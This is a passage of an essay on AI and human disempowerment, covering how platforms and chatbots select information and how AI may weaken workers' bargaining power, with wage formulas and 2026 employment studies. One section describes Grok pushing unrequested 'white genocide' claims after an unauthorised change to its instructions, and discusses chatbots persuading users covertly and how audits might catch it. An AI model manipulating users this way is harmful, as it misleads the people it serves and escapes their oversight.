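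Platforms had a similar incentive before AI. The journalist Liz Pelly reported in *The Ghosts in the Machine* (2024) that Spotify had a programme for adding low-cost tracks by anonymous studio musicians to its mood playlists. AI makes such tracks even cheaper, but Spotify's influence over what people hear comes mainly from its control of the playlists.

### If people choose the source, have they lost power?

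Changing someone's beliefs does not always disempower them. If a chatbot gives someone accurate figures about a pension reform and they change their mind as a result, they are better able to pursue their own goals. Lukes's worry about power over what people want applies more clearly to someone who doesn't know that anyone is steering them. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

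Choosing a source also gives people less control than it seems to. A reader who buys a conservative newspaper knows roughly what to expect. Most people on X chose the platform but not how it ranks posts, since 76% of participants in Gauthier's experiment began on the default algorithmic feed. Those who later turned it off kept their political views.

People may even use a platform that they would prefer not to exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Each student is free to leave, but can't get everyone else to leave too. A better choice of apps wouldn't give students influence over that shared decision.

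An AI may select information to serve its owner, its user or neither, depending on who sets its goal. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics such as baseball or sinus treatment. xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions that users had not requested and that the company said was unauthorised.

The hostile posts in X's feed may benefit neither users nor the company. Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable fall in engagement when they ranked such posts lower. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, X and Reddit, and also report less polarisation without a loss of engagement. If that is right, platforms could show much less hostility at little cost, and they spread it partly because their formulas reward reactions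 of any kind. But a loss of engagement too small for these studies to detect could still cost a company with hundreds of millions of users a lot of money.

AI can also work for the user. The extension in Piccardi's experiment reordered X's feed without X's permission, and in principle anyone could have a similar tool that followed their own instructions. For now this works mainly in desktop browsers, because phone apps rarely let other software rearrange what they show. Deezer plans to give listeners an option by the end of 2026 to hide AI music from their search results, but the company could later withdraw it.

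### An owner who needs fewer people

Long before AI, a few companies selected most of what people saw, and advertising paid for much of it. There is also no good evidence that feeds change votes far more than Fox News did. The continuation view is therefore strong for the *selection* of media, which software had largely taken over before capable chatbots existed.

The bigger change is that an owner needs fewer people to cooperate. In December 2015, an undisclosed buyer acquired the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*. The paper's own reporters found out that the buyer was the family of the casino owner Sheldon Adelson, and published the story. An owner who wanted to slant that newspaper needed its staff to go along. A chatbot's owner can change what it tells millions of users by editing a paragraph of instructions, and only a handful of employees need to know.

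Audits by outsiders could partly substitute for those reporters. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes. This would probably catch something as crude as the Grok episode. It would work less well if a chatbot persuaded only certain users or adapted its arguments to what it remembered about each of them.

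Kulveit and colleagues expect a deeper change. Ideas have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems made, spread and selected culture for one another, harmful ideas could survive without human followers. Fraudulent streams on Deezer, in which machines play music made by machines, are a crude example. But the fraudsters do this to get money that human subscribers pay, and they would have no reason to continue if those subscribers left.

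## Labour markets: bargaining power before and after AI

The Las Vegas reporters could expose their new owner because he still needed somebody to write his newspaper. Most people have at least a little power of this kind at work. It comes from being able to leave, from having skills that are hard to replace, from belonging to a union and from the law. Economists often describe the result with a simple formula:

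$$w = b + \beta\,(v - b)$$

Here $w$ is the wage and $b$ is the best the worker could get elsewhere. The most an employer would pay to keep the worker is $v$, and $\beta$ is the share of the difference that the worker wins. For an imaginary bookkeeper, it gives these results:

| Situation | Best pay elsewhere | Most the employer would pay | Worker's share of the difference | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
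| Starting point | $20 | $40 | 50% | $30 |
| Another firm offers $30 | $30 | $40 | 50% | $35 |
| A strong union bargains for her | $20 | $40 | 75% | $35 |
| AI can do her work for $22 | $20 | $22 | 50% | $21 |
| The same, with a strong union | $20 | $22 | 75% | $21.50 |

The union is worth $5 an hour to her before AI and 50 cents afterwards, because there is so little left to bargain over. This example is still optimistic, since other firms could use AI too and would then offer her less. A minimum wage sets a floor for her pay, but no law requires a firm to hire her for more than $22.

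Employers could sometimes replace striking workers long before AI. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking illegally. They had rare skills and a union, but the government kept many flights going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work.

### Employers with few rivals

An employer that faces little competition for workers can pay them less than they are worth to it. Economists call this monopsony. Its strength depends on how many workers an employer loses when it cuts pay. If a 1% cut eventually costs it $\varepsilon$% of its workforce, the most profitable wage is

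$$w = m\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is what one more worker adds to revenue. With $\varepsilon = 4$, workers get 80% of what they add. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022) that a worker at the average American factory gets only about 65 cents of each extra dollar, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.9. This power shrank between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, then grew sharply, so it has not simply risen with time.

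Mergers show the effect more directly. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt studied American hospital mergers in *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021). After mergers that greatly reduced the number of competing employers, nurses and pharmacy workers earned nearly 7% less than they otherwise would have. Cleaners and cafeteria staff, who could take their skills to other industries, had no measurable loss in wages. Wage growth also slowed less where unions were strong.

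Some employers use contracts to restrict workers' option to leave. In a 2014 survey, about 18% of American workers said they had signed an agreement not to join a competitor, and many of them had low-paid jobs with no secrets to protect.

### Unions and private government

About a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, compared with a fifth in 1983 and a tenth today. In private companies the figure is now about 6%. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Henry Farber and colleagues used old opinion polls to show that union households earned roughly 10 to 20% more than similar non-union households in most periods, and that inequality fell when membership grew.

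Membership had also been near a tenth in the early 1930s, and it recovered after a 1935 law protected the right to organise. In Sweden, about two-thirds of employees still belong to a union, so technology alone doesn't explain the American decline.

Pay is only part of what workers bargain over. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that a workplace is a government, because some people give orders and punish those who disobey. She calls this government private when the people under it have no say in how it is run. In every American state except Montana, an employer can usually dismiss someone without a good reason. One of Anderson's examples is Apple, which made shop staff queue for bag searches without pay after their shifts. Staff sued, and Apple eventually agreed to pay almost $30 million.

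Tyler Cowen replies in the same book that employers must compete for workers, who can leave a bad boss. Competition does limit employers' power but, judging by the monopsony estimates, less than Cowen implies. Someone who quits may also lose health insurance, and their next boss may have the same powers. Anderson's complaint resembles Pettit's account of domination and applies even where managers are kind.

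Software has let these private governments supervise workers more closely. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, published in 2025, about 90% of managers in the United States said their firm used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across four European countries and was 40% in Japan. Much of this is ordinary scheduling software rather than advanced AI.

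At Amazon, software tracked how fast each warehouse worker handled packages and generated warnings and dismissals automatically, according to documents that The Verge published in 2019. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. The company said supervisors could override the system. A worker with a sick child can still ask a supervisor for leniency, but the supervisor now has to override a productivity figure that senior managers can see.

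Efficiency doesn't always require such tight control. In an experiment at 28 Gap clothing shops, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues gave some staff more regular shifts and more control over them, and productivity rose by about 5%. Unpredictable shifts had been costing both sides money, but staff lacked the power to change them.

### Did workers' share of income stay at 60%?

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. In the United States, it peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These official figures contradict Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the US share has been "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century".

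The claim rests partly on the Penn World Table, an international database that starts in 1950 and so can't cover a century. It also rests on the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 described stable shares as a regular feature of growth, which was much closer to the truth then. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr as saying that the US labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the war and began to fall in 2001.

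Part of the disagreement is about what to count, since the official series covers businesses other than farms, whereas Kulveit and colleagues refer to the whole economy. But labour's share is even lower on a broader measure. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

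The broader measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work. If a plumber who owns a van earns $80,000, part of that is pay for labour and part is a return on the van, but nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees do. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that this method accounted for about a third of the fall in the labour share up to then.

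Another dispute is whether to subtract the cost of replacing worn-out equipment before calculating workers' share of output. Suppose a company produces 100, pays its workers 55 and spends 15 replacing worn-out machines. Workers get 55% of total output, but about 65% of the 85 left after replacing the machines. AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so as data centres spread, the usual figure, which is based on total output, could exaggerate how much owners are gaining.

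American statisticians used to treat much of companies' spending on software and research as a running cost, but now count it as investment, which raises measured output and credits the extra to capital. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020) that this change accounts for essentially the whole long-run decline in labour's share of income. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, though the current official series clearly doesn't support the claim that labour's share stayed at 60% for a century.

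The timing of the fall is less disputed. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts the labour share at 63.9% in early 2000, and according to Phillips it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the fall since 2000 therefore came before capable chatbots existed. GDN Online lists weaker unions, factories moving abroad and automation among the causes. The share has dropped another point since early 2026, but two quarters are too few to show whether AI is responsible.

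### The same pay, a third of the share

A falling share doesn't have to make anyone poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60% of it. Output then triples while their share drops to 20%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 20% |
| Workers' pay | 60 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 240 |

If prices stay the same, workers can buy as much as before, but their share of income has fallen by two-thirds. If the price of land rises in line with total income, their pay buys only a third as much land.

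The United States has recently seen a mild version of the example. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% and real hourly pay by 0.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% at companies outside finance.

However, the labour share measures income, and a small group of workers can have great leverage even if their share of total income is small. In October 2024, a strike by about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas. After three days, employers offered a 62% rise over six years, and the final contract also limited automation. Their wages are a tiny part of the price of imported goods, but the goods could not get through those ports without dockworkers. Automation threatens that leverage even while their pay is rising, so they bargained over both.

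### Young workers in 2026

If AI is starting to make workers easier to replace, entry-level office jobs are a likely place to see it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could help with or take over. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

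Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Companies mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment has changed more than basic pay.

A serious weakness of the study, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, is that the most exposed jobs also tend to require a degree. In their main regression, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 when they control for education. When they also control for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Education might explain the gap, perhaps because demand for graduates fell for reasons other than AI. Education might also be part of how AI affects jobs, if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks.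 The regression can't distinguish these possibilities.

Iscenko and Millet (2026), economists at Google, call the diagnosis flawed and blame rising interest rates, which began to slow hiring before ChatGPT appeared. Their explanation fits the early part of the decline better than the later part, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that it gives firms less reason to hire young people, presumably because beginners are harder to train remotely.

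France has a similar pattern in hiring. In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the bank's figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet firms that used AI intensively had no clear difference in total employment from other firms.

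Those two findings are compatible. A firm of 1,000 people might normally hire 100 a year and lose 100. If it hires 80 and loses 85 because fewer people quit, its workforce shrinks by only 0.5%, even though it has a fifth fewer openings than usual.

A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused weak youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The news site Head Topics reported that youth hiring had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI. In an earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment had generally grown regardless of exposure to AI, and named trade tensions and rapid population change as possible influences.

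Population change could hide an effect of AI. *The Weakest Link*, by the Canadian research centre CSLS, describes how a surge of temporary residents increased competition for the jobs that young people usually take. Suppose AI cut youth hiring by 15% in exposed jobs, while the extra competition cut it by 15% in shops and restaurants. Comparing the two groups of jobs would show no effect of AI. Equally, AI may have had little effect, and the American and French gaps may have other causes.

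The findings conflict partly because the studies compare different outcomes (jobs, hires and firms' total staff) in countries with different economic shocks. AI probably explains some of the American gap, because the losses are largest where people use AI to automate work, but nobody has shown how much of the gap it explains. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

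A lack of openings weakens workers' bargaining power more than total employment suggests. A young accountant with only one job offer has to accept its terms, even if older accountants are doing well. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that AI may soon replace. This would leave fewer experienced workers later and make replacing them with AI more attractive.

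### From doing the work to supervising it

Many people who keep their jobs now do them differently. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies. Where these companies applied AI, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less of it operating processes by hand. The change had no consistent effect on the skills the jobs required.

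Software companies have gone much further. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work, as with the Bun rewrite.

That gives an engineer far more power to build things, but not necessarily closer control over the result. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now produces forty-five times as many. Reading all 4,500 lines in an eight-hour day would leave about six seconds for each. Engineers instead rely on tests, other AI systems and checking the parts that seem most important.

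The 90% figure also overstates how much Claude decides. Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. People still supervised that work. But Claude's share had been under 1% in February, so the gap between how much code it writes and how much work it leads may not last.

Workers who supervise machines have more bargaining power the harder they are to replace. An autopilot flies an airliner for most of a journey, yet American pilots are well paid and have strong unions. In 2023, Delta's pilots won pay rises of 34% over about four years. Pilots have rare qualifications, and the law requires two of them in the cockpit. A supermarket worker who watches six self-service tills also supervises machines, but the shop could train somebody else in an afternoon.

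Anthropic's engineers are closer to the pilots for now, because few people can judge whether an AI research project is going well. No law protects their position, though. An engineer who produces 45 times as much code may be easier to replace than before if a colleague could direct the same AI just as well.

Supervisors can also become worse at their work. In an August 2026 paper described by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that people who must constantly approve an AI system's actions may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Airlines regularly send pilots back to a simulator for much the same reason, but few offices do anything similar.

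### Could capital or public payments replace wages?

People who own shares in AI companies, or receive payments from a government that taxes those companies, could have an income without working. The AI researcher Beren Millidge shares Duvenaud's doubts about ownership. He argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that owners who no longer contribute to the economy would depend on AI systems to manage their wealth.

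The economist James Meade made the best case for ownership in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He worried that automation would reduce the share of income going to workers. He wanted property to be spread widely, both for the income it provides and because someone with savings can refuse a bad job, wait for a better one or start a business. In the bargaining formula, property raises $b$. If the bookkeeper's dividends let her hold out for $30 an hour, she can get $35, just as she could with a rival offer.

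But once AI can do her work for $22, no firm will pay her $30. She can live on her dividends without a boss ordering her about, which matters a great deal on Anderson's account, but she has no job she could threaten to quit. Property can therefore replace the independence that came with good wages much better than it can replace leverage over employers.

Shares carry votes, which might provide another kind of leverage, but savers often leave those votes to a manager, as with index funds. Ownership is also very unequal, with the richest tenth of American households holding almost nine-tenths of the shares that households own. In the example where output triples to 300, workers earn 60 in wages and owners receive 240. Workers would need half of all the capital to get back to 60% of total income, because 60 in wages plus half of the 240 makes 180.

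Sweden's unions once tried to gain control of companies through ownership. In 1976 their economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to union-run funds, which would eventually have owned a majority of the shares. Business owners fought the plan. The government adopted a much weaker version in the 1980s, and a later government abolished it. If one of the world's strongest labour movements couldn't win majority ownership, people whose work nobody needs would find it harder still.

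Public payments spread income more evenly but are easier to cut. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, halved it to $1,022 to help fill a budget gap, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. The payment is so popular that Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore it in full, but legislators have usually paid less than the old formula required. Alaskans' votes have preserved the dividend but have not determined its size, and most adult Alaskans also have jobs.

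### Whether the old remedies still work

American workers had lost much of their bargaining power before modern AI. Unions had shrunk, the labour share had dropped and software was already timing warehouse staff. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI may now be weakening the bargaining power of one group of young workers, but pay is still rising slowly and most people are still in demand. So far, the labour market evidence supports the continuation view.

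The new cause could still call for different remedies. An employer with monopsony power might pay $26 an hour to a worker who adds $40. A minimum wage of $32 would then raise the worker's pay, and the employer would still gain $8 an hour by keeping the worker. But if AI can do the same work for $22 an hour, the employer would use AI rather than pay the worker $32.

Researchers can look for this change in how employment responds to minimum-wage increases. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Doruk Cengiz and colleagues examined 138 American increases between 1979 and 2016. Pay rose, and the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the next five years. If similar increases began to reduce employment only in occupations whose work AI can do cheaply, that would be much stronger evidence of a break with the past than another record low in the labour share.
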